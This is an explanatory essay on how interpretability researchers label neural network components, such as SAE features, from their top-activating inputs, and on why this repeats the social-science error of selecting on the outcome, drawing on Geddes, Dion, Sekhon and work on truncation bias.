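# Selecting on the outcome when inferring what a network component represents

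## How a component is labelled from its strongest inputs

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts. Much of the work consists of deciding what a single part represents, usually by gathering the inputs that activate it most strongly and naming what they have in common. Social scientists use the term "selection on the dependent variable", or "selection on the outcome", for choosing cases by their value on the variable one wants to explain, and they have warned against it since the 1980s.

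### Neurons, directions and features

A neural network turns an input, such as a text or an image, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each position in a list is a neuron, and the number there is the neuron's activation for that input. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a neuron has a separate activation at each token. That activation depends on the token and the text before it, so an "input" to a language model's neuron usually means one token in its context.

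Single neurons are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed explanation, called superposition, is that a network may store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Such a combination is a direction in activation space. To measure it, one multiplies each neuron's activation by a fixed weight and adds the results, which gives one number per input, as with a single neuron.

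A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network trained to find useful directions of this kind. Its encoder computes an activation for each feature i from the model's activations x, as f_i(x) = max(0, w_i · x + b_i), with learned weights w_i and offset b_i. Its decoder approximates x by adding up one direction per feature, each scaled by that feature's activation. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt x and the total feature activation, which leaves most features at exactly zero on any given token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. The features therefore only approximate the network's activity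 and miss some of it.

The differences between neurons, directions and SAE features matter little for labelling. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats all three as functions that give a single number for each input. A component here means any part of a network that can be treated this way. This excludes larger structures such as attention heads, which output many numbers at once.

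### From corpus to label

Feature 31164353 in the largest of the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs shows how labelling works. Templeton and colleagues ran a corpus of text through the model, recorded the feature's activation at each token, ranked the texts by how strongly they activated it, and looked at the top 20. One of the excerpts they print mentions a park next to the Golden Gate bridge, another describes a guard on the bridge, and a third is about reaching it before sunset. They labelled the feature "the Golden Gate Bridge", the obvious label for these excerpts.

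A person can label a handful of features this way, but researchers use a language model to label millions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical pipeline. They ran a sample of 10 million tokens of web text through the model in stretches of 256 tokens and stored every nonzero feature activation. For each feature, they showed Llama 3.1 70B 40 activating excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their activations listed, and asked for a short description. They put the cost at about $200 per million features.

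Pipelines differ in which excerpts they pass on. Paulo and colleagues draw theirs from across the range of activation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses only the ten highest-activating sentences per feature, while *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines up to ten top examples with five from each quartile of the nonzero activations. In *SAEVerbalizer* (August 2026), Meng, Guo and colleagues still called summarising a feature's top-activating examples a prominent approach, but they objected that the resulting label describes what the examples share, which may differ from what the feature represents.

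The last step is publication. Neuronpedia, an open platform for inspecting the internals of AI models, lets users search more than 50 million features and other directions, and in November 2026 it announced pages for 8.6 million neurons from nine models. In a typical entry, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labelled a feature of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, "levels of impact, difficulty, value". The page uses a corpus of 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each, mostly chat data, and the feature's activation density is 0.073%. If that density holds for the whole corpus, the feature is active on roughly 89,000 tokens, and a top-20 set would contain about one in every 4,500 of them.

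Other studies use labels made in this way. Meng and colleagues took up to 48,000 pairs of features and labels per SAE from Neuronpedia, filtered them, and used them to train models that describe features directly. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, attaches short labels to SAE features to help readers follow its results. Its protocol retrieves top-activating examples as the strongest evidence for a label and then checks the label against the strongest activation contexts, so both the evidence and the check come from the top of the activation range.

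The choice of labelling model can matter too. For another Gemma 3 feature, Neuronpedia lists three labels by three language models: one about named entities across languages, one about network communication, and one about Slavic patronymics such as those ending in "ovich". This is an extreme case, because the feature's density in the platform's corpus rounds to zero and the page shows no activating examples. But Johnny Lin, who created the platform, writes in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025) that automated labelling often gets a feature wrong.

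### What "represents" can mean

The claim that feature 31164353 represents the Golden Gate Bridge can mean at least three things, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

The label can mean that the feature is active on all inputs that involve the bridge and on no others. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a concept as a set of inputs and an SAE neuron as the set of inputs on which its activation is above zero. Under these definitions, the label is exactly right when the two sets are the same. Checking this requires looking at both sets, including any texts about the bridge on which the feature is zero.

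A label can also mean that the activation grows with the concept, so that a text mainly about the Golden Gate Bridge produces a higher activation than one that mentions it in passing. Templeton and colleagues found that their feature is weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. They suggest that activation strength may track the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept, but they also consider that the SAE or the label may be imperfect. For Oikarinen and colleagues, a good explanation approximates the whole function from input to activation, so it should cover the inputs that give low values as well as those that give high ones.

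Finally, it can mean that the model uses the feature to act on the concept. Reading texts is of limited help here, so one has to intervene. Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value while the model was answering a question, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature can drive bridge-related output, although that activation is far outside anything the network produces by itself.

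Philosophers draw a related distinction between carrying information and using it. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of how several disciplines talk about representation, starts from a minimal notion on which any internal state that carries information about something represents it, whether or not the information affects behaviour. On that notion, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A more demanding account by Harding, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) summarises, adds that the system must use the information to perform its task. A label drawn from top examples is at best evidence that the component carries the information, and that evidence is a correlation. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) point out that a feature can correlate with an attribute through background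 cues or things that often occur with it, without encoding the attribute.

These meanings can differ in practice. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes the model produce words to do with reputation but has no simple description in terms of the inputs that activate it. Lin gives a smaller example from a transcoder, a close relative of the SAE. Working from the feature's top activations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could label it only "citation numbers". The token right after the top activating token was always 8, and a method that also used those next tokens produced the label "say 8".

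Misrepresentation is a further complication for anyone who wants the sets to match exactly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a state that represents something should also be able to misrepresent it. *Representation in large language models* treats this criterion as unnecessary, but the possibility of misrepresentation is hard to dismiss. If the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active on a text about a different bridge, counting the mismatch does not show whether the label is too narrow or the label is right and the network mistook one bridge for the other.

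### The outcome and its explanation

In statistical terms, a component's activation is the outcome, or dependent variable, and the properties of the input (its subject, wording, language, position in the text and so on) are the explanatory variables. Labelling a component means finding which of those properties make the activation high on some inputs and low or zero on others. Researchers who keep only the top-k set, the k inputs with the highest activations, have selected cases by their outcome and see only high activations. Suppose the top 20 texts all mention the Golden Gate Bridge. The component may respond to that bridge, but it may instead respond to suspension bridges or to San Francisco, with the Golden Gate Bridge as the most extreme case in the corpus. Telling these explanations apart requires texts with lower or zero activation, which these researchers have discarded.

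### Predictive value and sensitivity

If we treat the concept and the component each as either on or off, every input in a corpus falls into one of four cells. Each letter is the number of inputs in that cell.

| | Component active | Component inactive |
|---|---|---|
| **Concept present** | a | c |
| **Concept absent** | b | d |

This table gives two different measures of how well a label fits a component. Predictive value is the share of activating inputs that show the labelled concept, P(concept | active) = a / (a + b). Sensitivity is the share of inputs showing the concept that activate the component, P(active | concept) = a / (a + c). Both terms come from medical testing, with the component here in place of the test and the concept in place of the disease.

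Oikarinen and colleagues give a toy example with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active only on the dogs and the cat, so "pet" is the right label, with a predictive value and a sensitivity of 1. The label "animal" also has a predictive value of 1, since everything that activates the neuron is an animal, but its sensitivity is only 0.5 because the neuron is active on three of the six animals. The label "dog" has a sensitivity of 1, since both dogs activate the neuron, but its predictive value is 0.67 because one of the three activating pictures is a cat. Looking only at activating inputs therefore doesn't reveal when a label is too broad.

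The same gap exists for features in real models. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, use the example of a feature whose activating texts are all harmful requests. Those texts cannot tell a researcher whether the feature is active on every harmful request or only on some arbitrary part of them. (Tian and colleagues define sensitivity slightly differently, as the chance that the feature is active on new texts resembling its activating examples, which lets them measure it without a label.)

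A component can have a high predictive value, meaning that most of the tokens on which it is active show the concept, and still miss most of the tokens that show the concept. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, about 600 times the base rate. Sensitivity is the share of the concept's tokens on which the component is active. By Bayes' rule, it equals the predictive value times the share of all tokens on which the component is active, divided by the share of all tokens that show the concept. At a predictive value of 81%, a feature active on 0.16% of tokens would be active on practically all the Arabic in the corpus, while one active on 0.016% would be active on only a tenth of it.

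Both shares also depend on the threshold for counting a component as active. Klotz and colleagues count any activation above zero. Oikarinen and colleagues count only activations in a top percentile, and *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) keeps only neurons whose activation exceeds 5.0. For the Arabic feature, raising the threshold from zero to 5 raises the predictive value from 81% to 98%. Someone reading a top-k set sees the predictive value at a still higher threshold, the activation of the k-th input, and may easily mistake it for the value over all activating inputs.

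These quantities have no settled names, and some papers use the same words in opposite ways. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as the prediction and the activation as the truth, so they call P(concept | active) "recall" and P(active | concept) "precision". Klotz and colleagues treat the feature as the prediction and human annotation as the truth, which swaps the two words. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) uses the words as Klotz and colleagues do.

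| | Share of activating inputs that show the concept | Share of inputs with the concept that activate the component |
|---|---|---|
| Medical testing | predictive value | sensitivity |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | recall | precision |
| Klotz and colleagues | precision | recall |
| *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* | precision | recall |
| Bricken and colleagues | specificity | sensitivity |
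| Templeton and colleagues | specificity | sensitivity |

In work on SAEs, "specificity" often means predictive value, as it does for Bricken and colleagues and for Templeton and colleagues. In medicine it means the share of cases without the disease that test negative, or d / (b + d) in the table above. When a concept is rare, that share is close to 1 almost regardless of how good the label is. Given its predictive value, the Arabic feature can be active on at most about 0.16% of tokens, and about a fifth of those lack Arabic script. Its specificity is therefore 81% in the SAE literature's sense and more than 99.9% in the medical sense.

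## Why a trait shared by extreme cases proves little on its own

Political scientists ran into this problem long before anyone labelled an SAE feature. In the 1980s, many of them tried to explain why a few developing countries had grown much faster than the rest by studying the countries that had grown fastest.

### Five fast-growing countries

The usual cases were Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. During their years of fastest growth, all five governments tightly controlled workers and prevented most protest. Many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow, and they had plausible reasons. Some argued that a controlled workforce attracts foreign investment, and others that export industries need skilled workers who are cheap and disciplined.

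Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, objected that these scholars had identified what the fast growers had in common but had not checked whether the slow growers lacked it. If many other countries repressed labour just as much and stayed poor, the shared trait would not explain the growth.

To find out, she took every developing country for which the World Bank collected data and added Taiwan. She left out rich oil exporters, Communist states, countries with fewer than a million people and those that had spent more than a third of the period in civil war. She measured growth as the change in national product per person between 1960 and 1982. No standard measure of labour repression existed, so she built one from the US State Department's reports on human rights. A country scored 1 if unions were free and strikes were legal and fairly common, as in India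 and Jamaica. It scored 4 if the government banned or fully controlled unions, strikes never occurred, or violence against workers was very severe, as in Syria and in Chile after 1973.

Repression is moderately high in all five famous cases, so it is unrelated to growth among them. In East Asia, repression seems to matter a great deal, with an r² (the share of the variation in growth that a straight-line fit on repression accounts for) of 0.56. Over the wider set of developing countries, r² falls to 0.07, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly, if anything. Geddes also tested only countries at least as advanced as South Korea, since some scholars could say their argument applied only to countries that had already industrialised to some extent, and found an r² of 0.01.

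The East Asian result is misleading because region is closely tied to growth. Between 1960 and 1982, the average growth rate was 5.2% in East Asia, 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa. Studying only East Asian countries therefore means mostly selecting fast growers, even without looking at growth rates.

Geddes cautions that her test relates growth to only one variable, so a real effect of repression might still appear in an analysis that controlled for other causes. Her four-point score is also rough, which tends to weaken any correlation. But the argument that repression aids growth had rested on the fact that fast-growing countries repressed labour, and in her data slow-growing countries did so just as often.

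### Two opposite mistakes

Geddes describes two mistakes people make with a sample like this. One is treating any trait the selected cases share as a cause of the outcome. The other is assuming that a pattern among the selected cases, or the lack of one, also holds for the cases left out.

These mistakes can lead to opposite conclusions from the same five countries. A scholar who compares their histories sees that all five grew fast and repressed labour, and credits repression for the growth. A careless statistician sees that differences in repression among the five explain none of the differences in their growth, and concludes that repression is irrelevant. Neither conclusion is justified, because all five countries grew fast.

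People who label components mostly risk treating a shared trait as the cause of high activation. They read the 20 passages that activate a component most, notice that all 20 are about bankruptcy, and write "bankruptcy". Someone who calculated correlations within those 20 passages would risk the opposite error of overlooking a real cause. Bankruptcy is present in all of them, so it cannot explain why one ranks above another, and the calculation would miss any effect it has. Even when a trait varies within the top 20, leaving out passages with lower activations usually makes a real relationship look weaker than it is.

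### The same top 20 for a good label and a bad one

Suppose a corpus contains a million passages, a component is strongly active on 100 of them, and all 100 have some trait C. A researcher who reads the top 20 will find C in every one. But whether C is a good label depends on how many passages in the whole corpus have it, including those the researcher didn't read.

| | C occurs in 125 passages | C occurs in 50,000 passages |
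|---|---|---|
| Strongly active, with C | 100 | 100 |
| Strongly active, without C | 0 | 0 |
| Not strongly active, with C | 25 | 49,900 |
| Not strongly active, without C | 999,875 | 950,000 |
| Predictive value | 100% | 100% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 0.2% |

If a component is strongly active on 100 passages and all of them have C, whether C is a good label still depends on how many passages have C overall. If 125 do, the component is strongly active on most of them and C is a fairly good label. If 50,000 do, the component is strongly active on only one in every 500 passages that fit the label. Reading the top 20 passages, or even all 100, wouldn't distinguish the two cases, since every one of them has C in both.

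Both columns can describe the same component in the same corpus. Suppose the 100 passages are all bankruptcy filings. Bankruptcy filings are legal documents, so both labels fit the top 20 equally well. If the corpus contains 125 bankruptcy filings and 50,000 legal documents, the label "bankruptcy filings" has a sensitivity of 80% and "legal documents" has a sensitivity of 0.2%. Oikarinen and colleagues list this among the common ways labels fail. All the highly activating inputs share a concept, but many other inputs with that concept don't activate the component.

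Most people would pick the narrower label here, because they know roughly what legal documents look like and that 20 random ones would not all be bankruptcy filings. In effect, they are estimating how common each trait is, which works well when the narrower trait is easy to spot. It works less well if the component responds to a phrase that appears in most bankruptcy filings but that no reader would think to mention.

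Bayes' rule shows which quantity is missing:

P(active | C) = P(C | active) × P(active) / P(C)

The left-hand side is the sensitivity. The top 20 passages are evidence about P(C | active), the predictive value, but only for the strongest activations. The program that ranks the passages can easily measure P(active) by counting how many exceed a threshold. In the example, P(active) is 100 in a million, or 0.0001. But reading any number of active passages cannot establish P(C), the share of all passages that have the trait. If the predictive value is 1, the sensitivity is 0.0001 / P(C), which is 0.8 when P(C) is 0.000125 and 0.002 when P(C) is 0.05.

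Measuring P(C) exactly would mean checking a million passages for C, but getting a rough estimate of the sensitivity takes much less work. The researcher picks ten passages at random from those that have C, without looking at their activations, and runs them through the model. If the sensitivity is 80%, about eight of them will activate the component strongly. If it is 0.2%, there is a 98% chance that none will.

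In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) inferred two concepts from the images that most activated one neuron in ResNet-18, an image-recognition network: small round whiskers and a dense curly coat. When they tested the concepts separately, the neuron's activation rate was 0.98 for the curly coat but only 0.26 for the whiskers. The strongest images alone had given good reason to propose either concept.

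### When selecting on the outcome is the right test

Selecting on the outcome was once normal in political science. It then came under harsh criticism, and as Panzano recounts in *Barbara Geddes, a Master of Comparative Politics*, the debate later became more nuanced. In *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, the Portuguese translation of a 1998 article, Dion (2011) defends the practice for one kind of claim.

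Dion's defence relies on the difference between necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition X is necessary for an outcome Y if Y never occurs without X, so that P(X | Y) = 1. It is sufficient if Y occurs whenever X does, so that P(Y | X) = 1. One tests sufficiency by collecting cases of X and checking whether Y occurred in each, and necessity by collecting cases of Y and checking whether X was present in each. Selecting on the outcome is therefore appropriate when testing for necessity.

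Dion argues that some of the labour studies Geddes discusses can be read as claims about necessary conditions, though he does not accuse Geddes of misrepresenting them. One scholar called union acquiescence a prerequisite for development, and another wrote that business owners thought capital accumulation impossible unless someone firmly controlled popular demands. If these scholars meant that growth requires repression, looking at fast-growing countries was a good way to test the idea. Slow-growing countries with repressed workers would not count against it, since a necessary condition does not guarantee the outcome.

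A labelled concept is necessary for a component's activation if the predictive value is 1, and sufficient if the sensitivity is 1. Many labels seem to imply both. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) interpret a label as the claim that a neuron activates on "all and only" the texts that refer to the concept, which makes the concept both sufficient ("all") and necessary ("only"). They tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and found high error rates even among GPT-4's most confident labels.

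One top-activating example without trait C refutes the claim that C is needed for high activation. But no number of top-activating examples with C can show that C is enough, because an input that has C but leaves the component inactive will never appear among them.

Dion also calculates how many cases one needs to support a necessary condition. He compares the hypothesis that X is necessary for Y with the alternative that X is present in half of all cases of Y, giving each a starting probability of 50%. One case of Y with X raises the probability of necessity to 67%. Four in a row raise it to 94%, and a fifth takes it past 95%. If the alternative is that X is present in 90% of cases, reaching 95% takes 29 cases by his count. By the same formula, 20 top examples that all have C would make necessity almost certain against the 50% alternative, but only 89% probable against the 90% alternative.

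This calculation assumes that the cases are a fair sample of the outcome. Dion's own design for studying revolutions draws at random from a list of all revolutions. A top-k set contains only the most extreme cases, so it can show that C is needed for activation as strong as that of the top 20, but it provides little evidence about weaker activation. For instance, exceptions are much more common among the weaker activations of Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature.

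Political scientists still disagree about which cases are relevant to a necessary condition. Dion holds that cases in which the outcome did not occur add nothing. Seawright (2002), in *Testing for Necessary and/or Sufficient Causation*, argues that every case is useful if researchers define the population carefully. Braumoeller and Goertz (2002), in *Watching Your Posterior*, reply by defending the methods Seawright criticises. The disagreement matters less for network components, because a researcher who checks every activating input in a corpus will find all the corpus's exceptions to the claim that the component activates only when the trait is present.

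### Conditions that are necessary but trivial

Even a true necessary condition can be useless as a label. Suppose 95% of the passages in a corpus are in English, and a component's top 20 passages all are. This is weak evidence that the component requires English text, because 20 passages chosen at random would all be in English 36% of the time. Starting from even odds, Dion's formula puts the probability that English is necessary at only 74%. And if it is necessary, it is probably necessary for many other components too, so the label would do little to distinguish this one.

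The obvious remedy, checking whether the trait is more common among active inputs than among inactive ones, can reject a necessary condition and accept an unnecessary one. Dion illustrates both errors with presidential elections. Oxygen is necessary for an election, but it is equally present in years without one, so it would fail the comparison. Election-night television programmes would pass, because they appear when there is an election and hardly ever otherwise, even though a country can hold an election without them.

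Rejecting oxygen does little harm when choosing a label, since a label should distinguish a component from others. Traits like the television programmes are a bigger problem. Suppose almost every bankruptcy filing in a corpus begins with a court case number in a particular format, and few other passages do. The component might respond to the number or to the filing's content. The two traits will have similar predictive values and sensitivities, so counting passages will not easily show which one the component responds to.

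Dion recommends choosing cases that share the outcome but differ in as many other ways as possible. For a component, that could mean looking for strongly activating passages about bankruptcy in newspapers, novels and emails as well as court records. He also warns against conditions vague enough to fit any case. "Formal language" is a risky label because a reader looking for it could find it in almost any 20 passages.

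### Comparing probabilities instead

Geddes also re-examined Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), which compares the revolutions in France, Russia and China. Skocpol argued that military pressure from abroad had helped cause virtually all revolutionary crises. Geddes tested this on Latin American countries with the social structure that Skocpol's theory requires, and counted a country as threatened if it had lost a war and had also either been invaded or lost territory. She found seven such defeats with no revolution in the following 20 years, one defeat followed by a revolution (Bolivia's, in 1952), and two revolutions without a recent defeat (Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979). She concluded that a broader set of cases would have led Skocpol to different findings.

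Dion argues that the seven defeats without a revolution are irrelevant if Skocpol meant that foreign threat was necessary for revolution. Mexico and Nicaragua would count against that claim, but a looser definition of threat might include them.

In *Quality Meets Quantity*, Sekhon (2004) asks whether revolution is more likely after a foreign threat than without one. In Geddes's data, one of the eight defeats led to a revolution. For countries without a recent defeat, he divides their history into 20-year periods and estimates a rate of about 1 in 18 or 1 in 34, depending on which countries he includes. Foreign threat is neither necessary nor sufficient for revolution, but revolution is two to four times more likely after one. This evidence favours Skocpol's argument, but it is weak because it depends on only three revolutions. Sekhon puts the probability that the difference is real at about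 94%.

Few labels are perfectly necessary or sufficient, so it is useful to compare P(active | C) with P(active | not C) for a label C. In the million-passage example, the component is strongly active on 0.2% of legal documents and on nothing else, so "legal documents" is true of the component but describes it poorly. The difference is far larger for "bankruptcy filings", because the component is strongly active on 80% of them and on less than 0.01% of other passages.

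Sekhon still accepts Geddes's criticism of Skocpol's design. Someone who looks only at revolutions cannot calculate the chance of a revolution with or without a foreign threat. Sekhon could estimate both only because Geddes had added cases without revolutions. Likewise, someone who looks only at a component's top-k set cannot estimate either of the two probabilities for that component.

A difference between them does not prove a cause either. Sekhon points out that a weak state may be more likely both to suffer an attack and to have a revolution, so foreign threat and revolution could occur together even if neither caused the other. The court case number raises the same problem for the bankruptcy component. It would help to know whether the component would still be active on the same passage without the number.

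### How components differ from countries

Selecting on the outcome leaves the same gap in the evidence whether the cases are countries or passages of text, but researchers who study network components can fill it much more easily.

Geddes had to grade each country's treatment of workers by hand, and she thought a full test of Skocpol's theory was practically impossible because it would require detailed knowledge of villages and landowners in every country since the French Revolution. Researchers studying a network component can easily record its activation on every passage in a corpus, so one who keeps only the top 20 has chosen to discard the rest. Judging whether each passage contains the concept takes more work, and a person or a language model can get it wrong. Even a complete record leaves out texts that the model could receive but the corpus doesn't contain.

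A component is also a deterministic function, so the same passage in the same context always gives the same activation, apart from tiny rounding differences. This matters because much comparative research relies on methods that John Stuart Mill set out in 1843, such as looking for the one circumstance that all cases of an outcome share. According to Sekhon, these methods work only if the outcome has a single cause, the cause always produces it, and there is no measurement error. He knows of no modern social scientist who believes that all three conditions hold in the social sciences.

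Components meet some of these conditions, because the activation follows from the input and a computer can read it almost exactly. But they often fail the single-cause condition. A neuron that responds to both academic citations and Korean text is active for unrelated reasons, and the only trait all its top examples share would probably be something as vague as "text". Sekhon adds that a deterministic relationship with several interacting causes looks random to anyone who cannot measure them all. Someone labelling a component usually cannot, so it still makes sense to report probabilities.

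The biggest difference is that researchers studying a network can write their own inputs. Mill's strongest method compares two cases that are identical except that one has the suspected cause and the other doesn't. A political scientist can't rerun the history of South Korea with free unions, but a researcher can delete the case number from a bankruptcy filing and run it through the model again. The comparison is rarely perfect, because editing a text tends to change more than one thing. Replacing "Golden Gate Bridge" with "Brooklyn Bridge" changes the bridge, the city and the words, so it usually takes several edits to find out which change mattered.

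Recent systems let AI agents do this kind of testing. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), an agent receives a description of a concept and has to find an SAE feature that matches it. It can submit up to 64 of its own texts at a time to see how strongly they activate the features. *SAGE* (2025) starts instead with a feature and its top examples. An agent proposes hypotheses about what the feature detects, including positive and negative cases, and reviews the test results before drawing a conclusion.

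Generated inputs also give some idea of how often features with good-looking top examples have low sensitivity. For each feature they tested in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, Tian and colleagues showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated the feature, including ten top examples, and asked it for ten new texts of the same kind. Of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, most were active on more than half of the new texts, but 82 (about 6%) were active on half or fewer, including 23 (about 2%) that were active on a fifth or fewer.

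The problem may be larger than these figures indicate. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features but tested only the 2,061 that were common enough and still reliably active on shortened versions of their own examples. The new texts also closely resembled the original examples, so the test cannot detect a label that is too broad. For a feature active on bankruptcy filings, GPT-4.1-mini would write more bankruptcy filings, and the feature could pass even if its published label were "legal documents".

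## What cutting off the lower range does to an inference

The label "legal documents" was too broad for a component that responds to bankruptcy filings. Reading only the strongest activations can also make a label too narrow or a real cause look weak. Both errors come from leaving out the lower part of the outcome's range, which statisticians call truncation.

### Truncated and censored samples

A truncated sample leaves out every case whose outcome is below (or above) some value. Greene (2010), in *Limited Dependent Variables*, uses the example of a 1987 newspaper article, which reported that the typical "upper affluent American" made $142,000 a year. The survey covered only households with incomes of at least $100,000, about 2% of the total. The mean for all American households was about $25,000. Greene estimates that mean at $25,554 using only the article's numbers and the assumption that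 the logarithm of income is normally distributed. Without an assumption of that kind, we could infer little about the rest of the households from the top 2%.

Censoring loses less information than truncation. Every case stays in the sample, but values beyond some limit are recorded as the limit, as if a survey listed everyone below the poverty line as exactly on it. An SAE encoder censors feature activations by replacing every negative result with zero, so a passage that almost activates a feature gets the same value as one that comes nowhere near. A researcher who then keeps only the top 20 passages also truncates the sample.

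### Why the slope shrinks

Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, show the effect of truncation with invented data on regional governments. The example builds on Robert Putnam's argument that governments perform better where civic life is stronger. Each government has a score x for "civicness" and a score y for performance. The best-fitting line for all the governments is y = 15.5 + 0.77x, so one more point of civicness goes with 0.77 more points of performance. When they keep only the governments with performance scores of 120 or more, the slope falls to 0.18.

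The original line reaches 120 at a civicness of about 136. A government with less civicness than that enters the sample only if something else, such as a strong economy, lifts its performance above what its civicness predicts, while one with more civicness can enter without that help. The low-civicness governments in the sample therefore have other unusual advantages, which make up for much of their disadvantage in civicness and flatten the line.

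The size of the effect follows from a short derivation. Suppose that

y = α + βx + ε

where ε stands for everything else that affects the outcome, and has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ at every value of x. The sample keeps only cases with y above a threshold t. A case gets in when ε is greater than t − α − βx, or equivalently when ε/σ is greater than z = (t − α − βx)/σ. The mean of a standard normal variable, given that it exceeds z, is the inverse Mills ratio, λ(z) = φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. Therefore

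E[y | x, y > t] = α + βx + σλ(z)

In the full population ε averages zero, so the last term is missing. Raising x by a small amount lowers z by β/σ times that amount, so the slope in the truncated sample is

β − σλ′(z) × β/σ = β(1 − λ′(z))

The derivative λ′(z) equals λ(z)(λ(z) − z), which is always between 0 and 1. The slope therefore keeps its sign but shrinks towards zero, and it shrinks more when fewer cases pass the threshold.

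| z | Share of cases at this x that pass the threshold | Share of the true slope that remains |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 63% |
| 0 | 50% | 36% |
| 1 | 16% | 20% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 7% |

In Collier and Mahoney's figure, 23% of the slope remains. The slope of an ordinary straight-line fit to a truncated sample won't match the formula at any single point, because z changes with x. Greene notes that the size of the error depends on how x is distributed, but that in practice the estimates are usually too close to zero. Collecting more cases from above the same threshold doesn't remove the error. Cameron (2010), in *Censored and truncated data*, calls the estimate inconsistent, meaning that it doesn't approach β however large the sample becomes.

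If every selected case has the same outcome, a regression gives an effect of zero whatever the true effect is. Collier, Brady and Seawright (2023) explain in *Critiques, Responses, and Trade-Offs* that this happens because the other causes must exactly offset any difference in x. A researcher who marks the top 20 passages simply as "active" has a sample of this kind.

Truncation can bias an inference about a network component even though the same input always gives the same activation. Collier and colleagues point out that truncation causes no bias in a fully deterministic model, because such a model has no ε, but this applies only if the model includes every cause. For a component, ε consists of all the properties of a passage that affect the activation and that the proposed label leaves out. It disappears only when the label accounts for the activation completely.

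Truncation also matters to people who care only about the top of the range. In the figure, governments A and B both pass the threshold, A barely and B with almost the highest score. They are equally far above the original line, so their difference in civicness accounts for nearly all of their difference in performance. If the line is fitted only to the high performers, most of that difference appears to come from other factors. Someone who studies only excellent governments would therefore still need data on mediocre ones to explain why B does better than A, provided that the same causes operate throughout the range.

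Collier and Mahoney also use the direction of the bias to question part of Geddes's study of labour repression. Truncation should have weakened the correlation between repression and growth, but the correlation was much stronger in fast-growing East Asia than in the wider set of countries. They suspect that the two groups weren't comparable. Geddes's test on more advanced countries seems to omit Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines, which are in the East Asian group, and Collier and Mahoney would have classified Chile and Argentina differently. This is a fair objection to treating the contrast as a demonstration of selection bias, but they agree that the studies Geddes criticised needed to include slow-growing countries too.

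### Choosing cases by the suspected cause

Selecting cases by x, by contrast, does not bias the slope in a linear model. Suppose a researcher keeps only governments with a civicness of 120 or more. At each remaining value of x, the sample still includes all the governments, lucky and unlucky, so ε still averages zero and the expected slope is still 0.77. The estimate is less precise because x varies less. If the true relationship is curved, the slope describes only the part of the range the researcher kept.

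A researcher who wants cases with high outcomes can select on a suspected cause instead of on the outcome. Michael Porter's *The Competitive Advantage of Nations* (1990) studied ten countries that were already competitive in world trade or rapidly becoming so. Collier and Mahoney suggest that Porter could instead have picked countries with extreme values on some factor he believed made them competitive. Most of them would have been competitive anyway. For a component, the equivalent is to collect passages about weapons without looking at the component's activations on them, then measure how high those activations are.

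The method has two conditions. First, the suspected cause must not be a result of the outcome, which is easy to satisfy here because an activation can't change an existing text. Second, the analysis must include the other causes that vary with the suspected one, which is harder. If most of the collected passages about weapons are newspaper headlines, the researcher may attribute an effect to the topic of weapons when it is partly due to the headline style.

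The researcher also needs passages that are not about weapons. As Collier and Mahoney note, a sample in which the suspected cause never varies is as uninformative as one in which the outcome never varies. If every passage is about weapons and every one activates the component, the component might be active on all text.

### Unusual combinations at the top

People who study a few cases closely tend to overestimate the less common causes, whereas the statistician underestimates the main one. A case usually reaches an extreme outcome because several causes are favourable at once. Someone who examines it carefully will notice the less common causes, often correctly, and may then assume that they matter just as much in ordinary cases. Collier and Mahoney call this "complexification based on extreme cases".

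Collier and Mahoney's example is *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974), in which Alexander George and Richard Smoke studied crises where the United States had failed to deter an opponent. They concluded that the standard theory of deterrence was too simple, because real crises involved more complex variables and processes. Collier and Mahoney admire the book but reject this inference. Even if the simple theory were right, a close study of failures would find complications, because these are the cases in which something unusual outweighed the usual causes. Finding complications is therefore poor evidence against the theory.

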